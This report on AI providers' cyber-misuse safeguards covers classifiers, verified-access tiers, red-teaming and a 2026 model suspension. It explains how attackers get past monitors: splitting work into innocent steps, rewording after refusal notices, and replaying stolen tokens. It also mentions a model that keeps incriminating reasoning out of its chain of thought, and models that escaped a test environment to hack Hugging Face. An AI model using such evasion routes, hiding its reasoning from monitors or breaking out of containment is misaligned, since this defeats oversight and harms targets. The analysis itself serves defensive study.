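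The loss to users seems moderate on general agent work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, close to Opus 4.8's 15.8% on the whole benchmark. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap of about five points is only a rough measure of the hand-over's effect. On cyber work, the hand-over appears to remove nearly all of Fable 5's advantage. Anthropic's system card for the model, *Claude Fable 5*, concludes that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers detect them so reliably.

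The safety of a hand-over depends on the model that receives the request. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which is presumably true of the hardest ones. But when Anthropic examined the flaws in the Amazon report, Opus 4.8 could identify all of them and reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Opus 4.8 is also easier to manipulate than Fable 5. In automated tests of offensive tasks lasting up to 400 turns, attacks succeeded 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.4% against Fable 5, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, so these rates are weak evidence about sophisticated intrusions. They do suggest that an attacker who needs help only with simple tasks could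 get it from Opus 4.8.

Legitimate users need to be told about the hand-over so they know why the answer got worse, but attackers can use the same notice to learn which wording triggered the classifier and try again with different wording.

### How much of the refusal sits in the weights

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) includes figures that help to separate the effect of trained refusal from that of the safeguards around it. It gives the full results of the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, the internal test of advanced requests on which Sol scored 1.5%. OpenAI ran the test on ordinary Sol, on Sol without its system-level safeguards, and on two models it had trained specially for security work.

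| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without system-level safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards raised Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all of the refusal on these prompts comes from the model's weights. Lack of skill doesn't explain the low rate. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol, partly to reduce refusals. The extra training improved some skills, but Sol still did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, a hard test of exploit writing, under the test's standard limit of 300 turns. Astra shows the same pattern, completing 3.5% of the advanced requests without the standard system-level restrictions.

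The classifiers may well block most such requests too. The result would be the same, because the model declines even when they are removed. To find out whether they do, OpenAI would have to run GPT-5.6-Cyber, which seldom refuses, behind the default classifiers. It hasn't published that comparison.

Everyday defensive work gives almost the opposite result. The model itself mostly complied, and the refusals came from the system around it. The default safeguards block nearly all proof-of-concept exploits, while the looser settings for approved defenders allow about nine in ten. Switching to the looser settings took Sol from 8% to 66% and Astra from 7.4% to 76.9% on red-teaming tasks, in which a security team imitates an attacker. Both models reached 100% on finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

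The difference arises because OpenAI trains its models to decline what its policy prohibits, and uses the monitoring system to restrict other dual-use help that only some customers are allowed. This division is sensible because the company can change the system's settings for one account but can't easily give each account its own weights. It trained a separate model for a few approved customers who need the most sensitive help.

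It also means that a low completion rate can make a model seem more resistant to misuse than it would be if its weights leaked. A thief with a copy of Sol would rarely meet refusals when asking for a proof-of-concept exploit, but would still meet them on the advanced requests until further training removed them.

### Why long agent tasks are harder to screen

The purpose of an agent's work is harder to judge than that of a single question, where the evidence is in the question itself. An agent may take several hundred steps, and most of them, such as listing files, reading a function, running a test or changing a line, look the same whatever the purpose. The step that reveals the purpose may come early, occur in another session, or never occur at all.

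An error rate too low to notice in a chat can also interrupt many long tasks, because the classifier can make a mistake at every step. If it wrongly flags one step in 1,000, independently each time, the chance of at least one interruption in a legitimate 200-step task is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt long-running agent tasks, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

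The same multiplication should help to catch attackers, as long as each step of an attack contains something the classifier can recognise. If the classifier had a 2% chance of recognising each step of a 200-step attack, it would flag at least one step about 98% of the time. But if an attacker splits the work well enough that each step looks legitimate, the classifier flags the attacker's task about 18% of the time, as often as a legitimate user's. Making the classifier stricter then blocks both groups equally.

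OpenAI relies on a related argument about jailbreaks. Because useful help with an attack takes so many turns, an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn would have to put in rapidly increasing effort and would get worse work from the model. This is a good reason to worry less about jailbreaks that work only once. The argument doesn't hold for a universal jailbreak, which the attacker can reuse at every turn, and an attacker who splits the job into innocent steps may not need a jailbreak at all.

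The main remedy is to examine more of the work at once. OpenAI has let its monitors use more context for accounts it considers high risk, so the monitors have a better chance of connecting steps that look harmless separately. It hasn't published how much this improves detection. Wider context can also help legitimate users, if it shows that the person asking for an exploit has spent the past hour fixing the same flaw in their own project.

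Agents add the risk that a model may attack something without being asked. OpenAI therefore runs a separate monitor on Astra that reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes the model writes before it answers. The monitor can pause or end a task that seems to go beyond the user's instructions, but it runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it steps in. It also can't link the steps or pause the task for some requests made through OpenAI's programming interface, because they carry no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its chain of thought contains and less likely to put incriminating information there, which makes the notes less dependable as evidence.

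### Reviewing accounts and keeping logs

Reviewing activity afterwards gives the provider its best chance of recognising work that an attacker has spread over time. OpenAI's systems score account activity, and accounts that pass a set threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. Repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities at scale count against the user even if each attempt failed, so a refusal can be useful as evidence as well as for withholding help.

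The provider can also do more at this stage than answer or block. OpenAI can watch the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for verified access, or cut off the most advanced cyber capabilities. In more serious cases, it suspends or bans accounts. OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool and expects it to catch some defenders, so the milder steps matter.

Enforcement is harder when a business builds a product on OpenAI's models, because thousands of people may use the same business account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach a safety identifier to each end user's requests, so that it can act against one person. Without the identifiers, OpenAI may have to choose between restricting the whole product and letting the attacker continue.

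An account restriction takes effect quickly, but gathering the evidence to justify it may take longer, and by then the model has already given its answers. Although review can't take back an exploit that the attacker has copied, it can prevent the next one and help the provider find requests that its classifiers missed.

Enforcement depends on records. Anthropic made 30-day retention mandatory for all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. With a month of records, investigators can follow an operation that looked harmless on any one day, though a patient attacker could spread the work over a longer period. But a hospital or bank then has to leave its prompts, which may include private code and details of unfixed flaws, on someone else's servers for a month. Forrester warned customers that safety monitoring and potential government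 visibility are "now adjacent concepts". OpenAI has kept its promise to some customers not to retain their data, even with Astra's new monitor, and accepts that it can't always explain in detail why the monitor stopped a task.

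## Giving verified defenders fewer refusals

Verified access lets a provider check who is asking instead of guessing from the request. Users prove their identity and describe their security work, and the provider then relaxes some safeguards for their accounts. Claiming in a prompt to be a security professional isn't enough, because attackers do the same. The operators of an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 told its model Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms, according to The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*.

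The earlier calculation shows how a provider benefits from verifying users. If answering an attacker causes an expected $200,000 of harm and refusing a legitimate user costs $50, the provider should refuse when more than about one requester in 4,000 is an attacker. If one in 1,000 members of the public is an attacker, but only one in 20,000 verified users is, it should refuse the public and answer verified users. But if a successful attack would cost $100 million instead of $1 million, the break-even point moves to one in 400,000, and the provider should refuse users who have passed only that identity check. This is the basic reason for having several tiers, with stricter checks for more dangerous help.

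### OpenAI's programme, from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI expected other providers to offer similarly capable models soon, some of them open-weight, and wanted defenders to have its own models first. Individuals could go through an automated identity check, and a few organisations could get more permissive models. Members were still banned from stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

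In April, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to examine compiled software without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. The company wrote that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted objective, increasingly automated criteria. Bank of America, Cisco and CrowdStrike were among the first organisations to join, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

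OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using one published vulnerability. With the default safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit to check that a patch worked. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the live attack and tested it on a local server. The request didn't show that the user had permission to attack the live system. OpenAI had checked who its members were, but still relied largely on their word about what they were allowed to test.

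OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. A June update improved its skill slightly, and the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. Blue suits someone who analyses malware or checks patches. A penetration tester will probably need Red, because Sol's own training still makes it refuse nearly all of the most sensitive requests.

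OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. At its launch in September, the company blocked exploit creation and promised Daybreak members more access later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. By the end of November, OpenAI had set these terms:

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
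| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except inside an organisation approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

In August, Blue was enough to get fewer refusals on the company's leading general model, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red. Even approved members have to turn on the looser settings, so they can keep the standard safeguards for routine work.

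OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and offered it to a limited number of Red customers. The company told reporters that it had added identity and account security requirements, increased monitoring, and made the model check in with OpenAI more often when a user requests something high-risk (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Approval therefore gives a customer a more capable model as well as fewer refusals, so a mistaken approval does more damage.

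A legitimate customer could also cause harm if the model attacks a system outside the agreed test. To make GPT-6 Cyber follow instructions about which systems to leave alone, OpenAI trained it partly on a simulation of an incident that summer, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Anthropic's programme, from Glasswing to three tiers

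Anthropic began with a much smaller group when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. The early partners included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, and the model wasn't meant for the public.

The June launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 opened the model to many more people. A paired release like this lets a provider sell its best model to everyone without first working out which customers are defenders. But deciding who gets Mythos then matters as much as the classifiers on Fable, because an attacker wrongly given Mythos gets much the same help as one who gets past Fable's classifiers.

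A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, already offered a single level of relaxed safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 and divided the scheme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them as follows:

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Individuals and organisations can apply.
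- Red Team Access covers penetration testing, exploit development and building offensive tools. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 approved users.
- Specialized Access covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks, by teams with permission to test them. Only organisations can apply, with up to 25 approved users.

Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access. The model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 now has at least four levels of cyber safeguards, one for the public and one for each tier. The safeguards for biology and other dangerous subjects stay in place at every tier.

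The higher tiers require evidence that the applicant does offensive security work. An in-house red team has to show that its employer has a real security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate or a bug bounty that has run for at least a year and pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The process therefore checks permission to some extent, as well as identity, but Anthropic still relies on the team to tell the truth about each test.

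A penetration testing firm may need only one credential, such as recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A small firm without one can instead offer a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report or client reference. These requirements would stop most impostors, but a patient state-backed group could probably meet some of them through a front company, since skilled attackers can find a flaw and report it for the credit. Anthropic warns that meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers may still catch such a company.

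### How the two programmes compare

These are the main terms at the start of December 2026.

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals for Blue; businesses for Blue or Red; governments through their own form | Individuals for Defense; organisations for any tier |
| Proof of identity | Identity check for individuals; details of the organisation and its security work for businesses | Photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, for individuals; business registration for organisations; evidence of offensive work for higher tiers |
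| Account security | Physical security keys for individuals; extra setup, including approved internet addresses, for GPT-6 Cyber | Two-step login and short-lived keys for Defense; also background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing connections for higher tiers |
| Records of use | Approval doesn't include an exemption from data retention | Members must accept data retention unless they already have an exemption |
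| Still forbidden | Work without permission or with malicious intent; passing access to outsiders | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent |
| US government's role | Received GPT-5.4-Cyber for testing | Helps review every application for Specialized Access |

OpenAI's ban depends on whether the user has permission, which the model often can't verify. Anthropic's list consists mostly of harmful results that no ordinary security test should produce, so it may be easier for a classifier to apply. The most debatable item on the list is denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system until it stops working, because some companies pay for tests of whether their websites would survive one. Anthropic refuses to help anyone with these attacks, including teams that test power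 grids.

Approval doesn't end refusals at either company. Anthropic warns that members may still get refusals during permitted work, and OpenAI keeps some safeguards even for Red.

### Individuals and small organisations

An organisation can show a provider its business records, monitor its staff and issue secure devices. An individual usually can't do most of this, even if they are an excellent researcher, so OpenAI and Anthropic both allow individuals to do less. OpenAI offers individual researchers fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but keeps the standard safeguards on Astra and the GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models. Anthropic lets individuals on a paid plan apply to use Mythos 5.2, its strongest model in the programme, but only for defensive work.

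Anthropic's choice seems better for someone who needs a strong model to understand difficult malware, but it also gives that model to a thief who steals an individual's account. OpenAI has moved further from its April position. In August, it announced both Blue and Red for "approved individuals and organizations". By the end of November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although some had access as an exception. Someone who maintains widely used open-source software alone may need the best model as much as a bank does.

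Mistakes in the checks are also harder on individuals. In August, OpenAI allowed no retry or appeal after a failed verification. It also removed some individuals from Blue while correcting a fault in its verification process, apologised, and told them they might not regain access. In the forum post *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April wrote that their work email address wasn't eligible for the new security settings, so they opened a personal account on the advice of OpenAI's support staff. They passed the identity check there, but OpenAI still turned them down.

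Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, and it acknowledged in an earlier version of its help page that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Those times are reasonable for a planned test but could be far too long for a company that applies after an intruder has got in.

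### Foreign applicants and the US government

Checking an applicant's passport doesn't show who might force them to share their access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists several reasons for refusing an organisation, including the legal environment it works in and the risks that someone could divert its access or compel it to hand access over. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI asks on its application form whether the applicant is a government body or is working for one.

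This caution makes sense, because an honest security firm may have no lawful way to refuse its own government. But it hurts defenders in ineligible countries. Attackers can strike a hospital in any country, and its staff then need to analyse the malware. Anthropic doesn't publish a list of eligible countries, so foreign applicants can't easily predict whether they will be approved.

The US government's part in Specialized Access raises a harder problem for foreign companies. A foreign electricity company that wants to test its grid by attacking it needs approval from an American company after a review involving the US government, and it may not want either to know which of its systems it is worried about. But the same help could let an attacker cause a blackout, and the government may know things about an applicant that Anthropic can't find out. Most infrastructure operators should be able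 to avoid the problem, since Anthropic considers Defense Access enough for them. Anthropic is also working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

Verified customers can still lose access if the developer suspends the model itself. When Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its trusted partners lost access to Mythos 5 as well.

### Private records

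Data retention especially worries security teams, because a log of their prompts would be valuable to an attacker. But if someone stole an account with reduced safeguards and no logs, the provider might have no record of what the thief asked for.

Anthropic requires data retention but honours the exemptions that some organisations already have for Fable or Mythos, at least for internal work. It is also building a system that would let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI warned in April that access to permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention. It now approves access and zero data retention separately, and a customer who uses GPT-6 Cyber without retention has to set up a feature called Private Safety Processing. Either arrangement would be a reasonable compromise if it let the provider detect misuse without keeping a large store of its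 customers' secrets.

Customers also worry about what else the provider will do with the records. In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including its safeguards, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would use their work to train models that competed with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only for preventing abuse. The original message described a broader use. Repeated misunderstandings of this kind could undermine a programme that depends on defenders handing over sensitive work.

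### Selling the access on

A provider that approves a security firm hasn't checked the firm's customers. If the firm builds a chatbot on the model and lets customers enter any prompt, they get the reduced safeguards without being verified. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to share access with outsiders, but makes exceptions for partners. Axios reported in August that Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and others are allowed to build the models into security products and services.

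Anthropic decides which products to accept according to how much control the customer gets over the model. In a managed service, the applicant's staff run the model and give the customer only a finished report or a patch. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, customers use a tool such as a scanner but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for both, but it limits constrained products to Defense Access and requires data retention. It doesn't yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model.

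This is a sensible boundary, because a customer who can't give the model instructions can't easily use it for another purpose. The customer could still misuse the results. A report on the flaws in a company's network would help anyone trying to break in, so the firm has to confirm that its customer owns the network.

### When the wrong person gets in

A verified account is worth much more to an attacker than an ordinary one. Someone who steals a Red account needs no jailbreak to get GPT-5.6-Cyber to write an exploit. The theft may also be harder to notice, because requests that would look suspicious on an ordinary account are part of the owner's normal work. OpenAI told members in an email, reposted on bubbles.town, that their access could make them more attractive targets.

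The best-documented case of diverted access involved a guessed web address rather than a stolen identity. A small group that communicated through a private Discord channel reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed the address using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model ever since and still had access, but hadn't used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had found no effect on its core systems.

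The group never had to pass the checks that Glasswing's partners went through. Even if a provider chooses its customers carefully, a contractor with a working login can let others in unless the provider also limits what that login can reach. The lack of reported attacks is reassuring about this group, but it is little evidence of what a criminal would have done with the same access.

Hardware keys are meant to stop phishing, a more ordinary kind of theft. If a defender types a password and a one-time code into a fake login page, the thief can use both on the real one. A physical security key responds only to the genuine site's address, so a fake page gets nothing useful. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use such keys since 1 September. Particle News reported that OpenAI's Advanced Account Security setting also removes passwords and recovery by email or text message, so a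 thief can't get in by taking over the owner's inbox or phone number. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login for Defense Access, as it already does for the higher tiers.

These keys protect the login but not the session token that the browser then stores to keep the user logged in. Malware on the computer can copy that token, and The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes how a thief can then replay it without logging in. OpenAI's shorter sessions give the thief less time, and its list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber should block requests sent from elsewhere. Anthropic requires managed devices with malware protection for Specialized Access. It is also phasing out long-lived API keys, which programs use to connect and which work for anyone who copies them.

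Limiting the number of users also helps. If each approved user had a 1% chance per year of losing control of their account, independently of the others, a team of 75 would have about a 53% chance of losing at least one account in a year, and a team of 25 would have about a 22% chance. Defense Access has no default limit on users, and on Anthropic's Team plans it applies to every user, whether or not they do security work. The help available at that tier is less dangerous, but an attacker targeting a large company could have hundreds of accounts to try.

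None of these controls would stop an approved employee who decides to attack someone, because the login, device and address would all be genuine. Background checks may reduce that risk, and logs may help investigators afterwards. OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse.

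## Testing the safeguards and grading a bypass

An attacker without a verified account has to get past the safeguards, so providers try to find bypasses first. They use red teaming, in which testers attack the model as a criminal would and report what worked. Red teaming can't prove that a safeguard holds, because the next tester may think of something new. When someone finds a bypass, the provider has to judge how serious it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed over a bypass of Claude Fable 5, and customers lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

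### Who does the testing

The provider's own staff usually test the safeguards first. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Outside testers then look for what the staff missed. They include private firms and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce.

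Companies also automate the search for bypasses. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one Nvidia A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, bypasses that work across a wide range of harmful tasks. It planned to keep the automated search running after launch. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests again.

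Independent researchers may find bypasses after release, but they need somewhere to report them. Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to collect reports of security flaws. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

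Testers also have to agree on what counts as a failure, which is difficult because so much legitimate coding resembles misuse. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise defining failure before testing starts and scoring the request separately from the answer. A malicious request that gets a useless answer is then a less serious finding than one that gets working malware. They also count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They want security experts to examine what coding agents build, because a harmless program can look dangerous.

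Results also depend on how much of the system the testers attack. OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak test on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in use. This measures trained refusal well, but a jailbreak that succeeds there might fail against the full product. Anthropic relied on this distinction within days of Fable 5's launch, when a researcher publicly claimed to have broken the model's safety controls. The company replied that the demonstration didn't bypass the safety classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. A jailbreak that defeats the model's own refusal without producing anything the classifiers should have stopped exposes a real weakness in one layer, but it doesn't help an attacker much.

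### What testers found in 2026

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously released model.

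That is a good result, but attackers could still find a universal jailbreak. Suppose the testers spent 3,000 hours and found nothing. If discoveries arrive at a constant average rate, that result is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with one discovery per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a thousand attackers who each spent ten hours would find ten on average. This is a pessimistic bound, because most attackers are presumably less skilled than the testers and the provider can ban them while they try. But it helps explain why Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

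How much an hour of testing shows also depends on how capable the attacker is relative to the target model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) reports an experiment with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and the gap in capability between attacker and target predicted the success rate well. The paper forecasts that an attacker of fixed ability, such as a human, will become less effective as target models improve. If so, a thousand hours of failed human attempts is better evidence that a model will resist human attackers than that it will resist someone using a strong model to search for jailbreaks. Automated searches like OpenAI's are therefore worth taking seriously, although it's hard to convert computer hours into human ones.

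Cost is easier to interpret, because an attacker can compare it with the likely proceeds of a crime. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports its results for four leading models tested under identical conditions. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for less than $300, a trivial expense for a ransomware gang. The figures don't separate cyber attacks from the other two kinds, so they are only a rough guide to cyber refusals.

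Oathout and colleagues also found large differences between hosted models. On 1,849 prompts seeking cyber misuse, the two best closed frontier models broke the rules less than 1% of the time. The other closed frontier models all stayed below 16%, which could still mean almost 300 violations each. The leading open-weight model reached 44%. The prompts cover many ways of asking for harmful help, but these rates don't measure how useful the worst answers were.

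A count of jailbreaks has a similar weakness. The bounty platform 0DIN checked whether jailbreaks it already knew about worked on successive Claude models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 tests short, so 11 is a minimum and the improvement may be smaller than it looks. The downward trend is still consistent with Anthropic's results. Because most jailbreaks unlock very little, 11 old ones can work on a model's first day even when thousands of hours of testing turn up no universal one.

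Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, is the newest independent measure. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. It also measures whether models answer harmless requests, because a model could otherwise top the ranking by refusing everything. Since the attacks are common ones, a good score is better evidence of resistance to casual misuse than of resistance to a determined attacker with a new method.

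### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A *minor* jailbreak gets the model to answer a request that the classifiers would normally block, but only one in the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak gets the model to do one dangerous thing. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate in severity because they give the attacker only that one behaviour. A *universal* jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

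Anthropic tries to keep jailbreaks that are easy to find narrow and make universal ones very hard to find, but it doesn't aim to prevent every minor jailbreak. It uses monitoring to catch whatever gets through, and gives this as its reason for requiring 30-day data retention on Fable 5.

A single success doesn't show how broad a jailbreak is. If someone gets a model to find five flaws in one program, they have shown that the method works on that program. Testers have to try it on other programs and other kinds of attack to learn whether it's narrow, and until they do, calling it narrow is partly a guess. A provider has an obvious interest in underestimating a jailbreak's breadth, and a security official may have an interest in overestimating it.

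### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive placing both models under export controls. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

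According to *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It cited national security authorities but, Anthropic says, didn't explain the specific concern. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about the jailbreak and had given it only verbal evidence of one.

According to a news report quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison, the suspension might end if Anthropic made its models impossible to jailbreak, though this might not be achievable. Otherwise, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said, it might depend on a change of attitude, so that officials no longer felt dismissed and "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". When Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for selected US organisations on 26 June, he wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic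 was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. Officials seem to have wanted the company's cooperation as well as a technical fix.

There is also a reasonable technical case for the directive. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If Fable 5's safeguards failed badly, anyone with an account could use those abilities. Three days after the launch, officials had a report of a bypass and no agreed method for judging how far it reached. An official with that information could sensibly have preferred to stop access before investigating.

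Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor, relatively simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It also argued that if the government recalled a model over every narrow jailbreak, developers would have to stop releasing new models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

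The company then tested its technical claim with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. An attacker with access to any of them would have gained nothing from those particular answers by Fable 5.

This is strong evidence about the answers in the report, but weaker evidence about the technique. If the same method had also worked on harder code, Fable 5 might have found flaws that Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its account of the tests covers only the material in Amazon's report.

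The word "minor" is also debatable for the exploit demonstration. Exploit development is on Anthropic's high-risk list, so judged by the type of request alone, the safeguards let through something they were meant to stop. Anthropic describes the bypass as a borderline case that reached only routine defensive work. That description makes sense if a jailbreak's severity depends on uplift, because Haiku 4.5's success suggests there was none.

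Anthropic responded with the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may provide information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 initially returned only for a set of US organisations.

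According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, testers in the department that had imposed the controls didn't consider the original safeguards weak. The suspension then produced a modest improvement against one technique, but it also left users without the model for almost three weeks and was followed by more false positives. The government may have gained more from Anthropic's subsequent agreement to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government tests.

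It is still hard to predict what would trigger another suspension. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating frontier models' capabilities but decided not to publish it. Developers who aren't shown the framework can't use it to prepare, and independent researchers who discover a bypass can't tell how officials would treat it.

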